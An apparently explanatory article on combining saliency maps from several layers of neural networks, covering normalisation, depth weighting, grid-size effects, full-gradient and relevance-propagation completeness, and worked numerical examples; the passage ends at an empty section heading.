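# Combining saliency maps from different layers of a neural network: scale, normalisation and weighting by depth

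## Saliency maps at different layers and why they are combined

A saliency map is a grid of scores that measure how much each part of an input matters to a chosen output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the input is a picture and the output is usually the score for one class, and people view the map as a heatmap over the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) traces one of the earliest versions to a 2014 paper by Simonyan and colleagues. This version scores each pixel by how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A network processes a picture in successive steps, called layers, and the intermediate results of any layer can also yield a map, called a layer map.

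Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tabby cat". A saliency map from an early layer traces the cat's whiskers and stripes, along with the weave of the sofa behind it, and its highest score is 0.02. A map from the last layer is a soft blob over the cat's head, with a highest score of 2. Adding the two maps gives scores of at most 2.02. When display software stretches the sum over the available colours, the early map accounts for about a hundredth of the range, so the viewer sees little besides the blob.

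These numbers are invented, but people who work with convolutional networks know the pattern well. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025), a brain-imaging study of age prediction, scaled its early-layer maps before adding them because shallow layers have lower activation values. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) distrust uniform sums for a similar reason, because deeper layers have larger activations and dominate the result. An unscaled sum may therefore gain almost no detail from the shallow layers.

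### Layers, channels and the shrinking grid

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. The numbers, called activations, record how strongly the pattern is present at each position. A layer with 64 filters has 64 feature maps, or channels. A ReLU follows most filters, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can combine simple patterns such as edges into more complex ones, such as a patch of striped fur and then a head.

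The grid shrinks as the image passes through the network. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and processes it on grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019, *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*). VGG16, an older classifier used in many of the experiments, ends with a 14 by 14 grid. On the simplest reading, each position in a 7 by 7 grid represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

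A position in a late feature map corresponds only roughly to the same position in the picture. *FAME* (2026) traced positions in late maps back to the input and found that they depended on regions of very different sizes. In the deeper of its face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the map drew on the centre of the face. A bright cell in the top row of a late map therefore does not necessarily mean that the top of the picture mattered.

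The last quantity needed is the gradient, the rate at which the class score would change with each activation. Once the network has produced the score, a single backward pass from output to input computes the gradient for every activation in every layer, so producing gradient-based maps for all layers takes little more computation than producing one.

### Three ways to score a layer

Let y be the class score before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and let gₖ(i,j) = ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) be its gradient. Gradient times activation multiplies the two and adds up the channels:

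m(i,j) = Σₖ gₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) call this method "linear approximation" in *There and Back Again*. The name fits because each product estimates how much the class score would fall if the activation dropped to zero while the gradient stayed constant. A position that counts against the class has a negative score. The layer total is the signed sum of all the scores in one layer map.

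Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first averages each channel's gradients over all Z positions in the grid and then uses that one average as the channel's weight everywhere:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i,j)

m(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i,j) )

The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues report that without it, the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class and locate objects less well.

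LayerCAM, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, goes back to a separate gradient at each position but keeps only the positive ones. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Classification and localization of maize leaf spot disease*, write the map of a single layer as:

m(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i,j)) · Aₖ(i,j) )

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) suggests dropping negative gradients because they tend to mark features of another class, such as a cat when one is trying to find the dog. With those gradients dropped, the outer ReLU in the formula changes nothing if the activations have already passed through a ReLU, since none of them is negative.

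Different saliency methods can produce maps of very different scale from the same layer. For example, suppose a layer has one channel with two positions, where the activations are 4 and 1 and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.3. Gradient times activation gives scores of 2.0 and −0.3, for a layer total of 1.7, while LayerCAM gives 2.0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.1 and gives 0.4 and 0.1, so its peak is a fifth as high. It also gives the second position a positive score, even though more activation there would lower the class score.

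This gap disappears at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. The network averages each channel over the grid before it classifies, so every position in a channel has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM is gradient times activation with the negative scores removed. At earlier layers the gradients vary across positions, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards that variation. Rebuffi and colleagues give this as the reason for Grad-CAM's poor maps at early layers.

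### Enlarging the maps

A 7 by 7 map and a 56 by 56 map must be enlarged to a common size, normally that of the input, before they can be added. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which fills each new cell with a weighted average of the four nearest old cells, giving nearer cells more weight. The result looks smooth but contains no new detail. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that such heavy enlargement also introduces artefacts.

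Enlargement also distorts sums, because it multiplies the number of scores while leaving their values about the same. At 224 by 224, each cell of a late 7 by 7 map becomes 1,024 cells, while each cell of an early 56 by 56 map becomes only 16. The sum of the late map therefore grows 64 times more than the sum of the early one, only because of the resizing. For this reason, the layer total always refers to the map before enlargement.

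### What combining is supposed to achieve

Layers are combined because early maps have spatial detail and late maps carry more information about the class. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers as the best compromise between the two. However, Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom-CAM* that small objects can vanish as the grid shrinks, and enlarging the last map will not bring them back. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who has to judge whether the border of a mole is irregular and cannot do so from a blob over the mole. *Region-CAM* (2025) describes the deep map as finding the object and the shallow map as supplying its finer details, so fusing them should give both.

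Early layers may carry more information about the class than their Grad-CAM maps suggest. In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced Grad-CAM's averaged gradients with weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. They then kept only the top-scoring half of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured how much the network's confidence fell. With maps from an intermediate stage of ResNet-50, the average drop was 75% for Grad-CAM and 39% for Relevance-CAM. At the last layer, the drops were 23% and 22%. So some of the apparent lack of class information in the earlier layer is due to noise in the gradients that Grad-CAM uses. In VGG16, however, the drop with Relevance-CAM's intermediate maps was still 72%, which suggests that networks differ in how early they separate classes.

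Simply adding the maps together has often failed to provide the expected detail. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, computed Grad-CAM maps at the five stages of VGG16, enlarged them and added them up. The sum overlapped with the true object outlines by 21.6%, compared with 25.3% for the last stage alone and between 10% and 14% for each earlier stage. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found a related problem when they trained networks on fused features. Shallow features were "buried" when added to deep ones, which they attribute to background noise rather than faintness.

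If early maps are merely faint, amplifying them recovers fine details such as whiskers, but if they are noisy, it also brings out background objects such as a sofa. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that LayerCAM's aggregation across layers may amplify activations unrelated to the target.

### A general form for the combined map

Most of the proposals fit one formula:

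M = Σₗ wₗ · Nₗ(mₗ)

Here mₗ is the map of layer l, Nₗ is a normalisation, wₗ is the depth weight that multiplies the layer map, and M is the combined map. A plain sum doesn't normalise the maps and sets every weight to 1. Ordinary Grad-CAM sets every weight except the last to 0. Mundhenk and colleagues squash each map into the range from 0 to 1 using its own mean and standard deviation, then enlarge the maps and take a weighted average. They expect later maps to be more accurate, because the network has by then discarded more irrelevant information, and say the weights can reflect this.

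Per-layer normalisation rescales each layer's map by its own statistics, as Mundhenk and colleagues do, while global normalisation rescales all the maps by one common factor. In the cat example, dividing each map by its own maximum brings both peaks to 1, so the whiskers count as much as the blob. Dividing both maps by 2 leaves peaks of 0.01 and 1, and the picture looks the same as before.

Dividing a map by a number is the same operation as giving it a depth weight. For example, dividing the early map by 0.02 multiplies it by 50. Equal weights after normalisation can therefore be very unequal weights on the original maps, and these weights change from picture to picture with the maxima. They need as much justification as any other set of weights.

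Some combinations fall outside the formula. Shi and colleagues scale each map to the range from 0 to 1 and take the maximum at each position, because averaging blurred the result. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried a weighted product of layer maps, and Domeniconi and colleagues clean up shallow maps by multiplying them by deep ones. Differences in scale between layers are a problem for sums but not for products, because multiplying one layer map by 50 multiplies the whole product by a constant, which disappears when the map is displayed.

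### Transformers

Transformers are the other main family of networks. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields a grid of 14 by 14 tokens, and many models add one extra token that they use to predict the class. Each layer contains an attention step, in which every token takes in information from the others in proportions that the model computes for each input. The proportions for one token, arranged on the grid of patches, form an attention map. In the standard design the grid stays the same size in every layer, so early and late maps have the same resolution, and spatial detail is a much weaker reason to combine them.

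Transformer layers also connect through the residual stream, the running sum formed as each layer adds its output to a token's vector. In most current designs, LayerNorm (which is unrelated to per-layer normalisation of saliency maps) rescales this vector to a standard size before each attention step. The effect of a layer's output therefore depends on its size relative to what the stream already holds, and the size of a gradient at a given depth depends partly on the size of the stream there. Sahar and colleagues evaluated their method and the established ones they compared it with on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but a way of balancing layers that suits one family may not suit the other.

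### How researchers test a map

Two common tests measure whether the map marks the object's location. The pointing game takes the map's highest-scoring point and counts a hit if it lands on the object. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, and Rebuffi and colleagues allow a margin of 15 pixels. A well-placed blob can score a hit, so detail in the map adds little to the score. Measuring overlap with object masks is more demanding. The tester keeps the positions above some threshold and divides the area they share with a hand-drawn outline by the total area the two cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). The result depends on the threshold, and Yang and colleagues tried 50%, 60% and 70% of the map's maximum.

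Other tests measure faithfulness, which is whether the map marks what the network used. Deletion blanks out pixels from the highest score downwards and tracks the class probability, which should fall fast if the map is faithful. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise fast. Both tests use pictures full of holes, which are unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may lower the probability. Remove-and-retrain deletes the top-scoring pixels throughout the dataset and trains the network again, so that it can learn to ignore the holes. If the map is good, accuracy should drop a lot. However, this examines a new network rather than the one the map was meant to explain.

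The pointing game, deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain use only the order of the saliency scores. Mundhenk and colleagues note that rescaling a single map by any increasing function preserves that order. Normalisation can change the results of these tests only because it happens before the maps are added.

Agreement with human attention is often measured as the correlation between a saliency map and the places where people looked or which they marked as relevant. It measures whether the map is plausible to people, which is different from location and faithfulness. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a classifier trained on X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to find the cross, so a faithful map highlights it and scores badly on both agreement with a doctor and overlap with the tumour.

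To avoid this problem, they built a dataset of coloured shapes on cluttered backgrounds that carry no information about the class, and trained networks on it to about 99% accuracy. In these images, the shape's outline is a reasonable approximation of what the network used, so testing whether a map locates the shape also tests whether it is faithful to the network. We can't assume this for ordinary photographs, where a combined map that fits the object better may still describe the network less accurately.

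## Whether the layers' totals can be added

Adding layer maps makes sense if each layer holds a different share of the output and the shares add up to it. If each map already accounts for the whole output, adding them counts the same evidence once per layer. Similarly, a bank account's deposits and withdrawals add up to its final balance, but adding its month-end balances counts the same money repeatedly.

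The general formula for combined maps, M = Σₗ wₗ · Nₗ(mₗ), can be applied whether or not the layers' totals can meaningfully be added. For ReLU networks, a short derivation shows that each layer's total of gradient times activation is a running total of contributions from the input and from the network's biases up to that layer. Adding these totals across layers therefore counts some contributions more than once.

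### Networks without biases

A bias is a fixed number, learned in training, that a unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs before the ReLU. Take a network that has none and double every pixel value. All the weighted sums in the first layer double. Doubling does not change their signs, so the ReLU outputs double too, and the second layer receives doubled inputs. This continues up to the class score. Pooling steps, which shrink the grid by keeping the average or the maximum of neighbouring values, preserve the pattern. So for any positive factor k,

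f(kx) = k · f(x)

Now let k be 1 + ε, with ε very small. The right-hand side has grown by ε · f(x). On the left, each input value xᵢ has grown by ε · xᵢ, which changes the score by ε · xᵢ times its gradient. The two changes must be equal, and dividing by ε gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the result for the input in this way. It also holds at hidden layers, because the part of the network above layer l is itself a ReLU network without biases, and its input is the layer's activations aₗ. Writing Tₗ for the layer total,

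Tₗ = Σ aₗ · ∂f/∂aₗ = f(x) for every l

Each layer's map is therefore complete, meaning that its values sum to the class score f(x). Adding the maps from L layers gives L · f(x), because the same score is counted once per layer.

For a layer's total to equal the class score in a bias-free network, everything that reaches the output must pass through that layer, which is not true if a shortcut bypasses it. The scores must also be gradient times activation with their signs kept. In the earlier example of a layer with two positions, these scores added up to 1.7, so a bias-free network with that layer would have a class score of 1.7. The LayerCAM map of the same layer adds up to 2.0 and the Grad-CAM map to 0.5. Adding such maps across layers does not give a whole multiple of the class score.

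Bias-free networks are practical as well as convenient for proofs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained three standard image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a variant of ResNet-50. They also lowered the contrast of the test pictures by multiplying them by a factor below 1. The ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy, while the bias-free one lost none, because when f(kx) = k · f(x), all the class scores shrink by the same factor and stay in the same order.

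The same experiment shows how far ordinary networks are from this ideal. Hesse and colleagues compared input times gradient with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from an all-zero baseline image to the input. Integrated gradients is complete for all of these networks, meaning that its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. The mean relative difference between the two methods was 79% to 98% in the networks with biases and at most 1.2% in those without.

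### What the biases contribute

Doubling the pixels of a network with biases does not double its output, because the biases stay as they were. Doubling the pixels and all the biases together does. The biases can therefore enter the derivation as extra inputs, and the result becomes

f(x) = I + B₁ + B₂ + … + B_L

Here I is the sum of input times gradient, and Bₖ is the sum of the bias-gradients in layer k. A bias-gradient is a bias multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. For simplicity, the final step from layer L to the class score has no bias. A bias there would add one more term.

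From the standpoint of layer l, only the biases in later layers are extra inputs, so f(x) = Tₗ + Bₗ₊₁ + … + B_L. Comparing the two equations gives the layer total:

Tₗ = I + B₁ + … + Bₗ

This is a running balance. It starts with the input's share, and each layer adds the share of its own biases. Summing the balances over all L layers gives

Σₗ Tₗ = L · I + Σₖ (L − k + 1) · Bₖ

A plain sum therefore counts the input's share and the first layer's biases L times each, and the last layer's biases once. In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, summing all their maps would count the first layer's biases 13 times and the thirteenth layer's once.

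A network with one unit in each of two layers is small enough to check by hand. Let the input be x = 2, and let

a₁ = ReLU(x + 1) = 3

a₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 2) = 4

f = 3a₂ = 12

| Quantity | Value | Gradient of f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Bias of layer 1 | +1 | 6 | +6 |
| Bias of layer 2 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Activation a₁ | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Activation a₂ | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The shares in the first three rows add up to 12, the output. The layer totals in the last two rows are 18 and 12, which add up to 30. The formula for the plain sum also gives 2 · 12 + 2 · 6 + 1 · (−6) = 30. Averaging the two layers gives 15, which is still wrong because the average includes only half of the −6. Subtracting each total from the next gives the shares of the two biases, +6 from the input (12) to layer 1 (18) and −6 from layer 1 to layer 2 (12).

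The biases happen to cancel in this example, but in real networks they can account for much of the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite an experiment in which the bias part alone was enough to classify more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes. The bias part can do this because the image determines which ReLUs are on, and so which biases reach the output. Srinivas and Fleuret add that batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that shifts and rescales activations using averages from training, acts as a further set of biases. In the networks they examined, these implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones.

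*Conductance*, a measure from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), removes the disagreement between 18 and 12. It measures the flow of integrated gradients through the units of a hidden layer. The scores in any single hidden layer add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, with or without biases. In the example, with a baseline of x = 0, both layers total 12. Adding them gives 24, which still counts the output difference twice.

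### The full-gradient decomposition

Srinivas and Fleuret call the input-gradients and bias-gradients together the network's full-gradients. In a convolutional network, a layer's bias-gradients form a map because a filter adds the same bias at every position but the gradient varies across the grid. The gradient is zero wherever the ReLU is off. These layer maps contain shares of the output, so adding them has a definite meaning. In VGG16, the combined map outlined the object well, but no intermediate layer's bias-gradients did so alone. The comparison was visual, and Srinivas and Fleuret had rescaled the maps before combining them.

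When the layers' grids differ in size, the sum stays exact only if enlarging a map divides each cell's value among its pixels instead of copying the value to each. The biases of fully connected layers cannot appear in the picture because those layers have no grid.

It is debatable whether a bias should get credit for an output. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The output is 1, but the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit. Full-gradients assign the whole output to the bias, which is the first 1 in the formula. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns it to the input, because the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to credit the bias because the alternative depends on the choice of baseline. But someone who wants to know which part of a picture mattered learns little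 from credit given to a constant. The problem is milder in convolutional layers, where the bias-gradient has a position.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no single saliency map can have both of two properties that the full-gradients have. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within each region the same ReLUs are on, so the network computes a linear function w · x + b. The first property, *weak dependence*, requires the map to depend only on w and b, and so to stay the same throughout a region. The reasoning is that the output is equally sensitive to a given pixel everywhere in the region, so the pixel's importance should not change. The second property, *completeness*, requires that some fixed rule recover the output from the map and the input. This is broader than the usual definition, and adding up the scores is one such rule.

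The proof counts numbers. For a picture with D pixel values, w consists of D numbers and b is one more, but the map has room for only D. Some pairs of different linear functions must therefore have the same map. A rule that uses only the map and the input would then give the same output for both functions, although their true outputs differ. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 have the same gradient, 2, so a map of gradients cannot distinguish them. A map that scored w + b would separate these two but would confuse 2x + 1 with x + 2. (The count assumes that the map varies continuously with w and b. One could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read the result as a heatmap.)

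Comparing with a baseline helps if the network has no biases or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, but not in general.

Methods that are complete therefore have to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives these scores:

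| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three points lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet the ranking of the two inputs reverses. This is because the scores also reflect the region between the baseline and these points, where x₂ mattered more. They may be reasonable for explaining how the output came to differ from the baseline, but they are a poor guide to what would change the output at these points.

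Full-gradients avoid the impossibility result because they keep one number for each pixel value and one for each bias. In the two-layer example, moving x from 2 to 2.5 leaves the gradient at 6 and the bias-gradients at +6 and −6, so weak dependence holds. The output rises to 15, which is 2.5 · 6 + 6 − 6, so completeness holds too. A combined map has only one score for each pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it whatever the depth weights.

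### Conservation in relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, repeats the full account at every layer by design. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by the requirement that the relevance scores of each layer add up to the same output:

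f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

Under a conservation law, each layer's relevance sums to the network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adopts this law as an axiom and notes that completeness at the input follows from it. Adding the relevance maps of five layers would therefore give five times the output, even if every step had worked perfectly.

In the simplest rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. In the two-layer example, a₂ starts with a relevance of 12. It received 6 from a₁ and −2 from its bias, for a total of 4, so a₁ gets 6/4 of 12, or 18. Of the 3 that a₁ received, 2 came from the input, so the input gets two thirds of 18, or 12. These values of 12, 18 and 12 are the same as the layer totals found earlier. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution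 methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the general proof that relevance under this rule is activation times a modified gradient, which in ReLU networks is the ordinary gradient.

Relevance grew from 12 to 18 on the way back, so the rule broke the conservation law. Bach and colleagues describe the difference as relevance that the bias absorbs or injects. For a unit with relevance R, bias b and weighted sum z (bias included), this amount is R · b/z. In a ReLU network it equals the bias-gradient, because R is z times the gradient whenever the unit is on. Bach and colleagues suggest that the missing or surplus relevance can be redistributed among the unit's inputs, which in the example gives each layer 12. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) points out that, without this redistribution, exact conservation requires a network whose biases contribute nothing and a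 rule that doesn't lose relevance in other ways. One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and that constant also absorbs some relevance.

Scores can satisfy conservation exactly and still be wrong. Suppose two inputs contribute +5 and −3 to an output of 2. A rule could divide the output in proportion to the absolute values 5 and 3, giving the inputs scores of 1.25 and 0.75. These add up to 2, but the input that lowered the output has a positive score. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that many solutions satisfy the conservation law, some of them unrealistic.

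### Shares within one layer

Relevance propagation does produce shares of a single total where two paths meet. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, a skip connection carries each block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. The relevance at that addition is split between the skip connection and the block, so the two shares can be added to recover the total.

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) consider several ways to divide relevance between a skip connection and the block it bypasses. Suppose the relevance at some position is 12, the skip connection carried a value of 3 and the block produced 1. An equal split gives each path 6. A split in proportion to absolute values, which they adopted after preliminary experiments, gives 9 to the skip connection and 3 to the block. They also tested sending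 all 12 through the block where the skip connection leaves its input unchanged. All three methods conserve relevance exactly, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

Using signed values instead of absolute ones can produce very large numbers. If the skip connection carried 10 and the block produced −9, splitting 12 in proportion to these signed values would give 120 and −108. These still add to 12, but either part would dominate a heatmap. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports this problem at skip connections and rescales the two parts to limit their size while keeping their total.

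The parts must be correctly scaled before they are added. Layer-wise relevance propagation usually divides by a unit's weighted sum, which is unstable when the sum is close to zero. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) divide by the unit's number of inputs instead, which conserves relevance only up to a factor. In a network with a single path, the factor is the same for every pixel, so the heatmap does not change. In a residual block, however, the two paths can end up on different scales, and adding them without rescaling produced visible artefacts in their example pictures. They therefore rescale each path so that its total at the start of the block equals its total at the end.

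The conservation law justifies this normalisation because it fixes what each path's total should be, and the rescaling restores that total. Dividing a layer map by its own maximum has no comparable justification, since nothing in the network requires every layer to have the same peak. However, a path's total can be close to zero when positive and negative scores cancel, and dividing by it then brings back the instability. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore claim to avoid dividing by small values except at skip connections.

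### What rescaling does to each kind of sum

When the maps hold shares of the output, per-layer normalisation stops them adding up to it. In the two-layer example, the shares are 12, +6 and −6 at x = 2, where the output is 12, and 15, +6 and −6 at x = 2.5, where the output is 15. Dividing each share by its absolute value gives 1, +1 and −1 in both cases, so the difference between the outputs is lost. Global normalisation avoids this problem, because undoing the common factor restores the output.

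Srinivas and Fleuret build the FullGrad saliency map from the full-gradients by taking absolute values and rescaling each map separately before adding them, so the sum no longer exactly equals the network's output. They describe FullGrad as an approximation for this reason. The sum would be exact without those steps and with the biases of the fully connected layers included.

When each layer's map already accounts for the full output, adding the maps does not divide that output among the layers. Normalising can make the combined total correct, but it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. In a bias-free network with two layers, both layer totals equal the output f, so any pair of weights that add up to 1 gives a combined total of f, whether the split is 50/50 or 90/10. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of depth weights over another. Equal weights also don't show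 that half of the output came from each layer, since the same halves would appear for every picture and every two-layer network. The second layer computes its activations from those of the first, so the two maps describe the same evidence at different stages.

A single multiplication raises the same difficulty. If f = u · v, with u = 3 and v = 4, gradient times activation gives 12 to u and 12 to v, because the output would be zero without either. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* deals with this case in the attention step, which multiplies two sets of numbers that each receive the full relevance. The paper normalises the two sets so that their combined relevance equals the original amount. This corrects the total, but the split between the two factors comes from the normalisation rule, because the product does not determine one.

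## Why early-layer maps are usually fainter in convolutional networks

A faint map does not mean that its layer contributes little. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times activation sums to the same total at every layer, yet the average score can differ a thousandfold between layers. Much of this difference arises because early layers have larger grids, which spread the total over more positions. The rest depends on how a method treats negative scores and noisy gradients and, for some methods, on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network.

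### The same total over more positions

Suppose the scores in two layers both add up to 10, one on a 224 by 224 grid and the other on a 7 by 7 grid. The average score is about 0.0002 over the first layer's 50,176 positions and about 0.2 over the second layer's 49, which is 1,024 times higher. In VGG16, where the last grid is 14 by 14, the later layer's average would be 256 times higher.

Enlarging the late-layer map from 7 by 7 to 224 by 224 leaves its average near 0.2, so its total rises from 10 to about 10,240. If the early-layer and late-layer maps are then added, the late one makes up 99.9% of the sum.

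One correction is to divide each enlarged map by the number of pixels each of its original cells covers after enlargement. For the five grids of ResNet-50, from 112 by 112 down to 7 by 7, the divisors are 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Every map then keeps roughly its original total. Dividing this way weights the maps by depth, and because the divisors depend only on the architecture, they don't change from picture to picture as a map's maximum does.

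Maps with equal totals can still differ in brightness. Suppose the late map's total of 10 is spread evenly over five cells, 2 on each. After division by 1,024, every pixel in the blob has a score of about 0.002. If the early map's total of 10 is spread evenly over 500 pixels along the cat's whiskers and the weave of the sofa, each of those pixels has a score of 0.02. The thin lines are now ten times brighter than the blob, so dividing by area can reverse the imbalance it was meant to remove.

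Grid size affects the scores through the gradient. If a channel has the value 2 everywhere, and the network averages it over the grid and multiplies by 3, the output is 6 whatever the size of the grid. But the gradient at each position is 3 divided by the number of positions, which is 0.06 on a 7 by 7 grid and 0.00006 on a 224 by 224 grid. Grid size therefore affects every method that uses gradients, including Grad-CAM and LayerCAM. It also affects relevance propagation, because that method divides a fixed total among the positions. Maps made from activations alone are unaffected, since the activation in this example is 2 on both grids.

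The type of pooling also affects how faint the early maps are. Average pooling over a 2 by 2 block gives each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the position with the largest value and nothing to the others, so within a channel the average falls to a quarter while the peak stays the same. VGG16 shrinks its grid by max pooling, so its early maps may be more sparse than uniformly faint.

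A constant factor makes no difference to how a heatmap from one layer looks, so authors have had little reason to be careful about it. In Lee and colleagues' paper on Relevance-CAM, the formula defines a channel's weight as the sum of its relevance over all positions, but the text describes it as an average. If someone adds the maps from ResNet-50's 28 by 28 and 7 by 7 stages, the choice between sum and average changes their relative weight 16-fold.

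The same choice arises in pruning, where engineers delete a network's least important channels to make it faster, and so need scores they can compare between layers. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, averaged gradient times activation over the positions of each channel, using the gradient of the training loss rather than of a class score. They found that the scale varied with depth and needed correcting layer by layer. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, placed a multiplier of 1 after each channel and used the gradient with respect to that multiplier, which equals the sum of gradient times activation over the positions. They report that these scores have a consistent scale across layers without correction. The area effect would predict this, but they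 also squared the scores, so the switch from averages to sums may not fully explain it.

### Activations and gradients on an arbitrary scale

The size of a ReLU layer's activations is partly arbitrary. For most of the methods discussed so far, small activations in early layers therefore can't by themselves explain why early maps are faint, although people often give this explanation.

Suppose one layer computes a = ReLU(Wh + b), where h is its input, and the next layer multiplies a by weights V. If we multiply W and b by any positive number c and divide V by c, the activations become c · a, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). The next layer then receives (V/c) · (c · a) = V · a, so the network still computes the same function. The gradient with respect to the activations is divided by c, so the product of activations and gradient does not change.

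The two-layer network from the previous section, with a₁ = ReLU(x + 1), a₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 2) and f = 3a₂, shows this at x = 2. With c = 10, the first layer becomes ReLU(10x + 10) and the second becomes ReLU(0.2a₁ − 2):

| Quantity | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation a₁ | 3 | 30 |
| Gradient at a₁ | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times activation at a₁ | 18 | 18 |
| Activation a₂ | 4 | 4 |
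| Output f | 12 | 12 |

The first layer's activation map is now ten times brighter and its gradient map ten times fainter, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed. Gradient times activation, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM all multiply an activation by a gradient from the same channel, so the factor of ten cancels. It also cancels in bias-gradients, where the first layer's bias goes from 1 to 10 and its gradient from 6 to 0.6, so their product stays at 6.

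In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used this freedom to rescale the weights of a trained VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, so that every channel had a mean activation of 1 over pictures and positions while the network's output stayed the same. They did this to generate textures, but the rescaling would also remove any difference in mean activation between the channels of early and late layers. A map that adds up the activations of all channels would still be about eight times brighter on average in the late layers than in the first, because the late layers have eight times as many channels.

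That rescaling gives each channel its own factor, which matters for NormGrad, a method that Rebuffi and colleagues propose. At each position, NormGrad multiplies the length of the gradient vector by the length of the activation vector. This product stays the same if all channels in the layer share one factor, but it can change if their factors differ. With two channels whose gradients and activations are all 1, NormGrad gives √2 · √2 = 2. If the first channel's activation becomes 10 and its gradient 0.1, the score rises to about 10.1. Since different positions rely on different channels, the rescaling can change the pattern within the map as well as its brightness.

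Skip connections limit how freely layers can be rescaled. Where a network adds the outputs of two paths, both must be on the same scale, so rescaling one requires rescaling the other by the same factor.

### Cancellation between positive and negative scores

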